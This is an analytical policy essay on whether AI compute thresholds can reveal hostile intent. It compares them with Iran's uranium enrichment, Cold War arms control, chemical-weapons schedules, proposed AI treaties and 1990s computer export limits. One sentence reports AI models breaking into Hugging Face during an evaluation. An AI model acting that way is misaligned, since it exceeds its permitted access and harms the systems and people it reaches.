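For a compute threshold, suppose that crossing costs every developer the same but that developers differ in what they gain from it. A developer crosses if the gain exceeds the cost. Crossing therefore reveals hostile intent when

civilian value < cost of crossing < hostile value

The civilian value is what crossing the threshold is worth to a developer with only ordinary aims, and the hostile value is what it is worth to a developer planning an attack. The amounts in the table are illustrative.

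| Cost of crossing | Civilian value | Hostile value | Civilian developer's net gain | Hostile developer's net gain | Who crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $20 million | $500 million | −$80 million | +$400 million | Hostile only |
| $10 million | $20 million | $500 million | +$10 million | +$490 million | Both |
| $100 million | $1 billion | $500 million | +$900 million | +$400 million | Both |
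| $600 million | $1 billion | $500 million | +$400 million | −$100 million | Civilian only |

With a cost of $100 million and a civilian value of $20 million, the hit rate is 100 per cent and the false-alarm rate is zero, so a crossing reveals the developer's intent. Any cost between $20 million and $500 million would give the same result, just as any y* between 1 and 2 does for Spence's employer. If the cost falls to $10 million, or the civilian value rises to $1 billion, both kinds of developer cross the threshold and the likelihood ratio is 1.

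If crossing a compute threshold is cheap, lawmakers could raise the threshold until crossing costs civilian developers more than it is worth to them. This fails when civilian uses are worth more than hostile ones. A cost of $600 million would then deter hostile developers first, and crossing the threshold would be evidence of civilian use.

Real developers differ in how much they value a large model. The false-alarm rate is the share of civilian developers for whom crossing the threshold is worth the cost, and the hit rate is the same share among hostile developers. Suppose that at a cost of $100 million, crossing is worth it for 90 per cent of hostile developers and 5 per cent of civilian ones. The likelihood ratio is then 90/5, or 18. If cheaper chips cut the cost to $18 million, and crossing becomes worth it for all hostile developers and half of civilian ones, the ratio falls to 100/50,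 or 2.

Unlike Spence's job applicants, who want the employer to notice their education, a hostile developer would prefer that nobody notice its training run. Once officials treat crossing the threshold as a sign of hostility, the developer also has to account for their response. If it expects to lose $450 million through sanctions or sabotage, a $100 million run costs it $550 million in total. That is more than the $500 million it stands to gain, so it will stay below the threshold or hide the run. Spence's employer also learns later how productive each worker is, and so corrects any mistaken belief about education. An authority may never learn what a developer was planning, so it could misread crossings for years.

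### Uranium enrichment in Iran

Uranium enrichment comes much closer to meeting the condition. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits easily, and centrifuges raise that share. A bomb needs about 90 per cent. The last column of the table shows roughly how much of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent is complete at each level. The figures come from the industry's standard formula, on the assumption that the plant discards uranium at 0.3 per cent and reuses the leftovers from later stages.

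| Level | Usual civilian use | Work towards 90 per cent already done |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Fuel for power reactors | About 70% |
| 20% | Fuel for research reactors | Over 90% |
| 60% | Almost none | About 99% |

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the lowest of these levels was the limit in the now-defunct 2015 agreement with Iran. Iran first enriched uranium to 20 per cent in 2010, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. The reactor did use such fuel. In April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant, Iran began enriching to 60 per cent. Officials again mentioned medical isotopes, but President Hassan Rouhani also called the step a response to the sabotage.

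A month later Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the *Financial Times* that only countries making bombs enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* likewise describes Iran's enrichment as far above what civilian uses need. Both statements indicate that uranium enriched to this level has little civilian value, but neither establishes that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Some civilian research reactors have even run on uranium enriched above 90 per cent, including the one in Tehran before Argentina converted it.

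By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By the IAEA's measure, that was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, but Iran's intent was still in dispute. The American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When Israel began bombing Iran in June, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons. A few days later Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb.

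Such a dispute can last because there are more than two possible motives. A government might enrich to 60 per cent to build a bomb, to be able to build one quickly in future (latency), or to have something to give up in negotiations. Suppose that, of 100 governments, 90 have only civilian aims, 8 want latency or bargaining power, and 2 want a bomb. Crossing the threshold brings penalties of 100 units, and its benefits are worth 20 units to the first group, 150 to the second and 500 to the third. Only the last two groups cross, so 2 of the 10 governments that cross want a bomb. Crossing therefore raises the probability that a government wants a bomb from 2 to 20 per cent and rules out a purely civilian purpose, but latency or bargaining power is still the most likely motive.

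### Whether civilian demand for compute has a ceiling

Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and their owners have little use for anything much higher. There is no known amount of training compute above which language models have little commercial use. Better models attract more customers, and companies competing for those customers trained the largest known models. A training run of 10^26 operations is expected to cost about $35 million in 2026, which is 7 per cent of the $500 million yearly revenue threshold California uses to define a large frontier developer. At the same price per operation, a run as big as the one xAI used to train Grok 4 for a commercial chatbot would cost about $175 million.

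Training compute is more comparable to the total amount of uranium enrichment work than to the enrichment level. A year's fuel for one large power reactor takes roughly 20 times as much of this work as the uranium for one bomb, so an inspector who measured only the amount of work would find electricity companies the most suspicious. The enrichment level is more revealing because it describes the material produced, and training compute has no such connection to a particular use.

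A government could set the threshold at a hundred times the compute of the largest commercial training run, where no company could yet expect to make a profit. But if training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, companies would reach the threshold in about three years. It would also miss many attackers, since an attacker who can do enough harm with a smaller model has no reason to train such a large one.

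The separation condition could still hold for particular developers, because a model has civilian value to a developer only if the developer has some civilian use for it. A commercial motive is a less plausible explanation for a $35 million training run by a company with no products or customers than for one by Google, although a well-funded start-up may also have no products or customers in its first year. The content of the training may also help show intent. A model trained mainly to find flaws in the control systems of one country's power grid would interest few buyers other than that grid's defenders and attackers.

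### Reports and silence

Reporting a training run is separate from carrying it out. When the law requires every developer above a threshold to report, ordinary companies do so because they must. A hostile developer also has good reason to report, since a routine report attracts less attention than a missing one. A report is therefore poor evidence of a developer's intent, even if its figures are accurate.

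In the earlier example of a thousand developers, cheap computing left 209 above the threshold, 2 of whom planned an attack. Suppose that 4 of the other 207 fail to report, through carelessness or dislike of paperwork, and that 1 of the 2 attackers also fails to report. A report then lowers the probability that a developer is planning an attack from about 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Failing to report has a likelihood ratio of about 26, meaning that attackers are about 26 times as likely as the others to do it, and 1 of the 5 developers who fail to report is an attacker.

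An authority can use this evidence only if it detects the undeclared runs, and attackers probably hide theirs better than careless developers do. If it finds half of the careless developers' runs but only a tenth of the attackers', the ratio for a detected undeclared run drops to about 5, and the chance that its developer plans an attack is about 5 per cent.

Unclear rules weaken the evidence too. Developers already disagree about how to count synthetic data and distillation. If the authority could detect every run, but 40 ordinary developers failed to report because they misread the rules, failure to report would have a ratio of only 2.6.

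In 2009, the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only days before, and it used a disagreement of this kind to defend the delay. It argued that it did not have to declare a plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA held that Iran had accepted a stricter rule and should have reported the plant as soon as it decided to build it. Iran's long silence was lawful under its version of the rule but looks like concealment under the stricter one.

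A declaration may also contain very little information. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began that morning (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). Seventeen months later, Iran had still not let them in (Al-Monitor, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). An official reading an AI company's disclosure statement in New York would learn just as little about what the company was doing with its models.

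### Refusal of testing, secrecy and military control

Other facts about a training run could carry more information about intent than its size does, provided they are less common among harmless developers.

Iran's refusal of inspections is a useful comparison for a developer that refuses outside testing. The IAEA wrote in November 2026 that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian text of the report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), with the comment that a failure to verify is not proof of diversion. The comment is correct, although it also suits Iran.

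Iran may also have reasons for keeping inspectors out other than hiding a bomb. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Iran also complained that a $20 million American reward for information could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran may also be bargaining. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026), Grossi said that Tehran now links the inspectors' return to a wider agreement.

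An AI developer might refuse testing because it fears outsiders will leak its methods, steal the model's weights or give lawyers material for a lawsuit. If the authority removes these reasons, for example by testing on the developer's own computers under a strict duty of confidence, a refusal becomes more informative because it has fewer innocent explanations.

Agreeing to a test is weaker evidence of good intent than it appears. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of the theory, defines a verifiable information game as one in which each type of actor can send some signal that no other type can send. In such a game, harmless developers could prove that they were harmless, and anyone who failed to do so would reveal that they were not. Tests of a model do not create this kind of game, because they examine the model and not its owner's plans. An attacker could submit an ordinary programming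 model and later use it to break into computer systems.

Secrecy is weak evidence of harmful intent, because commercial developers keep secrets too. OpenAI, for example, published almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4. Hiding a run from a regulator who is bound to confidentiality is more suspicious, and so is buying chips through shell companies. Even then, a Chinese company that trains on smuggled chips might be building a commercial chatbot and hiding only a breach of American export controls.

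Military control is more direct evidence of how a model will be used. It makes some military purpose likely, but armed forces also want models for translation, logistics and defending their own networks. A military connection is also weaker evidence in some countries than in others. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that outsiders find it harder to tell peaceful uses from military ones where companies are subordinate to the state and the civilian and military industries are closely linked. In such a country, many harmless projects will have military connections, which raises the false-alarm rate.

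Secrecy, refusal of outside testing and military control often occur together for a single reason, so multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence. Suppose the ratios are 2, 3 and 4 respectively. If every military laboratory is secretive and refuses outside testing, an observer who already knows that the military is in control learns nothing more from the other two facts. The combined ratio is then 4, whereas multiplying all three would give 24.

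### The view that thresholds were never meant to show intent

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that thresholds don't need to show intent. Heim and Koessler's first filter is meant to find dangerous models, and a model can be dangerous whatever its developer wants. For example, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, people could recognize the danger without supposing that OpenAI had planned the attack. The laws fit this view. The EU's presumption of systemic risk does not depend on the provider's motives. California's definition of a frontier developer uses the word "intends", but only to refer to how much computing power a company intends to use.

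This is right about the existing laws, and a likelihood ratio near 1 for intent is no reason to repeal a reporting duty. It is less reassuring about relations between states, because a government can still infer intent from a rival's large training run, whatever the law was for. Snyder describes Jervis's finding that leaders tend to overestimate how far their opponents intend the harm they cause. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo adds that personal biases and organisational interests influence which indicators observers find credible, so a country's leaders and its intelligence services may disagree about the same evidence. An agency that has spent years learning to count a rival's chips may be especially inclined to infer the rival's plans from that count.

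## Arms-control reasoning about dual-use technology

Governments had to judge their rivals' plans from rockets, satellites and uranium long before AI chips existed. They sometimes agreed on limits and sometimes failed to. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces much of the difference to two properties of the technology. Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. Integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, determines how much sensitive information that monitoring reveals.

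### Detection and disclosure

A government that signs a treaty wants to know whether the other side is cheating. When weapons look different from civilian goods, satellites and spies may be enough. When they look alike, inspectors have to go inside factories and laboratories. Four attributes make a technology more or less distinguishable:

- **Physical characteristics.** A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but the same microbe can serve a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme.
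- **Development pathway.** Shipyards built warships individually and merchant ships by simpler mass production, whereas one plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb.
- **Deployment pattern.** Armed forces may keep a weapon in places where no civilian would, such as an underground silo.
- **Conversion speed.** If turning a civilian product into a weapon takes a long time, observers are more likely to notice.

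Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and on its marginal cost, since cheap technologies spread more easily. High integration makes inspections risky because other weapons may share the inspected item's weaknesses or be kept near it. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones also learns how many it could make in a war, and perhaps how its power systems work.

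Allied inspectors faced both problems in Germany after the First World War. The country had about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both weapons and civilian goods. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe describe how the inspectors tried to separate general machinery from machines built specially to make weapons, such as gun lathes. But many machines could do both jobs, and one firm made artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors had to make repeated unannounced visits, which Germany accepted because it had lost the war.

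The two properties together give four zones:

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Permissive zone: a treaty needs little monitoring, and the monitoring gives little away | Detection problem: a treaty needs intrusive inspections, but states can afford to allow them |
| **Many uses** | Disclosure problem: inspections would reveal a lot, but states can monitor from a distance or restrict the inspectors | Dead zone: a treaty needs intrusive inspections, and they would reveal too much |

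### Evidence from 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on every technology that states have used as a weapon or to carry weapons in modern times. They count 24, from torpedoes to cyber weapons. Five changed so much that each appears in two periods, which makes 29 episodes.

| Zone | Episodes | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 2 | Agreements on both |
| Detection problem | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
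| Disclosure problem | 16 | Agreements on all, though victors imposed three of them on defeated countries |
| Dead zone | 5 | One agreement, on biological weapons, without any verification |

The two authors judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The evidence is weaker than these counts make it seem, because the authors rated both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and the theory makes only loose predictions for the two middle zones. A failed attempt to freeze missile numbers in the 1960s and the successful treaty on nuclear weapons both count as strong support. Only seven episodes fall in the permissive zone and the dead zone, where the predictions are precise.

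Technologies that moved from one zone to another are better evidence, because the governments involved stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

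### How satellites entered the dead zone

Early satellites, by contrast, could do very little, and their orbits often revealed their purpose. Spy satellites usually flew over both poles, so that the Earth's rotation brought new territory beneath them on each pass. In 1969 an American analyst concluded that published details of a Soviet satellite's orbit and signals were usually enough to identify its purpose. Satellites also had few uses and were expensive, so integration was low.

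In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. It has no inspections, because American officials were confident that their own intelligence services would notice a large deployment. The treaty was also easy to accept because ballistic missiles could deliver the same warheads more effectively and more cheaply, so neither side had much reason to cheat.

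Both properties changed in the 1970s. Space stations, and later the American Space Shuttle, could approach other spacecraft and dock with them. A spacecraft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Close approaches, which would once have pointed to a weapon, became common among harmless spacecraft, so their false-alarm rate as a sign of weapons rose. Armed forces also began to use satellites to aim conventional weapons and follow enemy movements, while businesses used them for shipping and surveying.

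The superpowers tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. President Carter's administration wanted a ban it could verify, and talks began in 1978. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans refused because they regarded it as civilian, but they could not find a way to prove that it would never attack a satellite. The Americans also suspected the Soviets of hiding weapons on ordinary satellites. The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In June of that year, the two governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles, which they could tell apart from civilian rockets.

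The Reagan administration described the dead zone almost exactly in a 1984 report to Congress. It argued that nobody could verify a full ban, because spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might solve that problem but would expose sensitive information and could harm civilian uses of space. The last round of talks, in the late 1980s, also failed, even though the two sides accepted detailed inspections of missiles in 1987.

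Politics probably contributed too. Reagan wanted missile defences in space, and a ban on anti-satellite weapons could have obstructed them, so his officials had reason to stress the difficulty of verification. That does not explain why Carter, who wanted a ban, could not get one.

### Why states accepted nuclear inspections

Military and civilian uses are at least as hard to tell apart for nuclear technology as for satellites, since a country can do most of the work towards a bomb under a civilian programme. A 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Yet most governments have agreed to let international inspectors into their nuclear plants.

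Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to nuclear technology's low integration. It produces electricity, explosives, medical isotopes and little else, and most of it is in isolated places. An inspector in an enrichment plant learns a lot about enrichment but almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's trade secrets, but mentioned no wider military risk. They also thought inspections could give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

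The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, but lets them enrich uranium if the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect the plants. Enrichment is largely separate from a country's other military and civilian activities, which limits what inspectors can learn. What they do learn can still harm the inspected country, as Iran's complaints about inspections and military strikes show.

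### Where training compute fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. To tell a military system from a civilian one, an inspector would have to examine its inner workings, and governments will fear that the inspection would reveal something about every other system built the same way. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, and accept that a government could then respond only after the damage was done.

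Vaynman and Volpe did not test this on computers, because their data set covers only complete weapons and the platforms that carry them. They do rate semiconductors and high-performance computers in their appendix, as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They also write there that no international agreement has limited such technologies, but that claim is too strong. Western governments jointly restricted exports of powerful computers during the Cold War, and Vaynman and Volpe elsewhere count export-control arrangements as arms control.

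For training compute, one rating is too coarse. The cluster of chips is easy to see, but the purpose of the training run is not:

| Attribute | The cluster | The purpose of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Large, hot and heavy on electricity | The same chips perform the same operations for a chatbot and a military model |
| Development pathway | Chips come from a few designers and factories | The same until late in training, when the developer may add specialised data |
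| Deployment pattern | Mostly a few very large data centres | Civilian and military customers can share a building |
| Conversion speed | Months or years to build | Weeks of further training, or none if the general model already has the ability |
| Range of uses | Science, business, intelligence and defence | Almost any office work, and much military work |
| Marginal cost | Halves about every two years | Falls faster, because training methods improve too |

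A cluster of 32,000 chips doing a three-month training run of 10^26 operations would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a town, if each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of networking and cooling. An intelligence agency could find the cluster from its power lines and cooling equipment, but couldn't tell from them whether the chips were training a programming assistant or a tool for attacking power grids.

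A limit on the quantity of compute removes the need to establish what the compute is for. There is a precedent in nuclear testing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Two years later they applied the same limit to peaceful explosions, such as those for digging canals, because a peaceful explosion could double as a weapons test. With a single limit, nobody had to prove what an explosion was for. However, a limit on quantity also restricts civilian users, and AI has far more of them than nuclear explosions ever did.

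A compute threshold also does not solve the disclosure problem, because inspectors who count operations need information from data centres that may be serving banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies at the same time.

### How assurance and espionage feed each other

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a bargain of this kind, in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above an agreed compute threshold and allow monitoring of those runs. A monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also indicate how quickly the monitored country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how its best laboratory organises training.

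Daley's main claim is that the two worries make each other worse:

1. A government fears espionage, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. The other government has less data and is less sure that nobody is cheating.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear of espionage.

Better AI software can find a hidden training run with less data, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data, including data that a rival stores now and analyses years later. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

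The history of nuclear testing illustrates the third step. Early in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the choice between three and seven was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, and no measurement could settle it. Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was true, but how much it would help a country cheat depended on assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the most alarming ones. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

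Daley proposes separating the evidence of compliance from all other information. A chip might use cryptography to confirm how much it had computed without revealing what it had computed. The inspected country should also be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

The cycle is plausible, but Daley does not measure its strength, and it does not always prevent agreement. After decades of refusing intrusive inspections, the Soviet Union accepted them for missiles in 1987. The bargain also depends on both countries wanting a warning. A country that expected a small lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to announce its training runs.

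A simpler objection to comparing AI with missiles is that trained models can't be counted the way missiles can, because a model is a file that its holder can copy as often as they like. A compute agreement partly avoids this problem by counting chips and operations, much as the IAEA counts kilograms of uranium instead of bombs. That is enough to detect new training runs, but not to track copies of a trained model.

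### How treaties choose their numbers

The IAEA's central measure is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material for which inspectors cannot rule out that a country could make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The earlier figure of about ten bombs for Iran comes from this measure, since 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235.

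The agency pairs this with a conversion time, its estimate of how long a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As for the metal | 1–3 weeks |
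| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Conversion times guide how quickly inspectors should detect a theft or diversion. The standard goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. A country with plutonium metal could still finish its bomb parts before the month was up.

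The Chemical Weapons Convention groups chemicals into three schedules and uses several thresholds, because the chemicals differ so much in their civilian uses. A plant must declare its activities above one yearly quantity and becomes open to routine inspection above another, usually larger, yearly quantity.

| Chemicals | Example | Declaration | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with almost no civilian use | Sarin | Above 100 g, for research, medical or pharmaceutical work | All declared facilities |
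| Schedule 2: the incapacitating agent BZ | BZ | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | Amiton, once a pesticide | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant can make 300,000 times as much phosgene as sarin before having to declare it, even though phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War. A lower threshold would bring much of the plastics industry under inspection. The high threshold is acceptable because the convention bans making any amount of a toxic chemical for use as a weapon. The thresholds only determine who must report and admit inspectors.

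The chemical industry was also unusually well prepared for inspections. National regulators already visited its plants, and by the 1990s its processes involved few secrets useful to competitors. Companies helped write rules that let them cover equipment and lock away documents during a visit. Biotechnology companies, whose research was newer and more valuable, opposed inspections, and an attempt to add verification to the biological weapons treaty failed in the early 2000s.

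AI companies resemble biotechnology companies more than chemical companies, since they guard their training methods and compete on them. But reporting duties in Europe and American states could gradually make them more like the chemical industry, by getting them used to outside scrutiny before any treaty requires it.

Both of the IAEA's numbers are hard to apply to training compute. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little in decades, but the compute needed for a given capability falls at least threefold a year. The conversion time of a finished model could be close to zero, because a model that can already break into computers needs no further processing. Inspectors would therefore have to act during training. Daley similarly argues that a regime that discovers a banned run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

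### What a low threshold costs

Lowering a compute threshold changes what inspectors have to look for. The table shows what a three-month training run at each threshold would require, assuming the same chips and 2026 prices as before.

| Threshold, in operations | Chips | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | $35 million |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | $3.5 million |
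| 10^24 | 320 | 450 kilowatts | $350,000 |
| 10^23 | 32 | 45 kilowatts | $35,000 |
| 10^22 | 3 or 4 | 4.5 kilowatts | $3,500 |

With a threshold of 10^26 operations, an agency can look for a few very large buildings, and most of the companies inside them are already well known. A run at 10^24 needs a cluster that fits in a room and uses about as much power as a large office block. A run at 10^22 needs only part of one server, so monitors would have to deal with universities, hospitals and small firms. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, lowering the threshold makes a forbidden run harder to detect from a distance and exposes inspectors to more unrelated secrets.

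A low threshold also makes an undeclared run weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose 10,000 developers a year train above a low threshold and 1 per cent forget to declare it, while one government deliberately hides a run. Then only 1 of the 101 undeclared runs was hidden deliberately. If 100 developers train above a high threshold, the same share forget, and the government still hides its run, 1 of the 2 undeclared runs was hidden deliberately. The real difference is probably larger, because a company is less likely to forget to declare a $35 million run than a much cheaper one.

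Small counting errors also matter more when the threshold is low. If the world has 12 million AI chips and monitors lose track of 1 per cent of them, the missing 120,000 could perform three or four runs of 10^26 operations at once, or 375 runs of 10^24. The IAEA has a similar difficulty with plants that handle plutonium in bulk. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms a year, where measurements are accurate to within 1 per cent, inspectors cannot account for up to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

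A high threshold avoids most of this but misses efficient, distilled and small scientific models. It works best as advance notice of the largest runs. An agreement meant to stop everyone from building a dangerous model needs a lower threshold.

### Proposed treaty thresholds for AI

Several draft treaties use compute thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has a Moratorium Threshold, beyond which states agree not to develop AI systems, and a Danger Threshold tied to duties to regulate AI. The post *new ai safety treaty paper out* summarises a review of later proposals and recommends a single threshold above which developers would face strict oversight, including audits of their models and information security.

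The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation which believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives these limits:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training | Above 10^22 operations | Report code, data and planned compute; wait for approval; accept monitoring |
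| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Any training | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Owning chips | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, costing about $500,000 in 2025 | Keep them in a monitored facility |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training that begins at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. It gives two reasons for such a low limit. Nobody knows how much compute a very dangerous model needs, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Training methods also keep improving, so the same amount of compute will produce a more capable model by the time an agreement takes effect.

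The draft would prohibit much of what developers now do openly. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so training either again would be illegal, although people could keep using them. The limit on further training would have ruled out the largest version of Thomson, at 4.6 × 10^23 operations, and probably the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1-Zero. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations and would have needed approval.

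The limit on chips fits the limits on training fairly well. *Article II*, a related set of treaty definitions from If Anyone Builds It, rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 16 of them would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, and about 2,500 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. Less precise arithmetic could halve these times. The owner of a small private cluster therefore could not secretly train anything like today's leading models by present methods. But the same 16 chips would pass 10^22 operations in under three weeks. For training runs between that point and the ban, the agreement relies on owners of small clusters to report themselves.

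Better training methods threaten the draft more than small clusters do. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 16 each year, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations will take 10^24 in roughly two to four years. The draft would therefore let a technical body revise the thresholds, and would restrict research into more efficient training and better chips. To check the research restrictions, governments would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, so inspection would extend from data centres to universities and company laboratories.

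This would require far more disclosure than nuclear inspections do. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site to approve each training run above 10^22 operations. MIRI proposes safeguards, such as letting staff examine the data only inside the developer's secure facility, but a Chinese or American company would still have to open its most valuable work to a body that its country's main rival helps to run. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts that both governments would refuse.

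The prediction assumes that other things stay equal, which MIRI does not expect. States reject inspections when the risks outweigh the benefits of an agreement, and a government that feared human extinction would accept risks that it refuses today. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI therefore proposes starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by advance notice of major training runs. The promise limits behaviour, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend, and the notice is a voluntary version of Daley's bargain. If the threshold were near 10^26 operations, the notices would concern a few large sites that each country can already see from space, and neither country would have to show the other its code.

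## Computer export thresholds from the 1990s as a test case

Through the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a speed threshold to certain countries. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials feared that buyers would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons or break codes. They had to raise the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up with it, so these rules are a useful test of how well a compute threshold works as the technology spreads.

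### What MTOPS measured

The Commerce Department began using MTOPS in 1991. Like FLOP per second, MTOPS measures a machine's speed, whereas the AI laws count the total operations in a training run. A computer rated at 28,000 MTOPS could in theory perform 2.8 × 10^10 operations per second.

Manufacturers calculated the rating from a computer's design. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the rating depended almost entirely on the processor's clock rate. It left out how fast the processor could fetch data from memory and how fast the machine's parts could exchange data. Officials, manufacturers and academics who met in December 1997 concluded that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

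### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

From January 1996 the rules divided countries into four tiers. Companies could sell to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, without a licence. Tier 2, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, had a threshold of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including Russia, China, India and Israel, and its thresholds caused most of the controversy. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

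| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Destinations | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General definition of a high-performance computer | Few supercomputers existed, nearly all of them American |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | As above | New technology and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Tier 3 | Machines up to 7,000 would soon be impossible to control; officials could not explain the 2,000 |
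| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers (from January 2000), 12,300 for civilian ones | Tier 3 | Faster processors would soon be on general sale |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Tier 3 | As above |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Tier 3 | Manufacturers expected to sell a 26,000 MTOPS machine widely in early 2001 |
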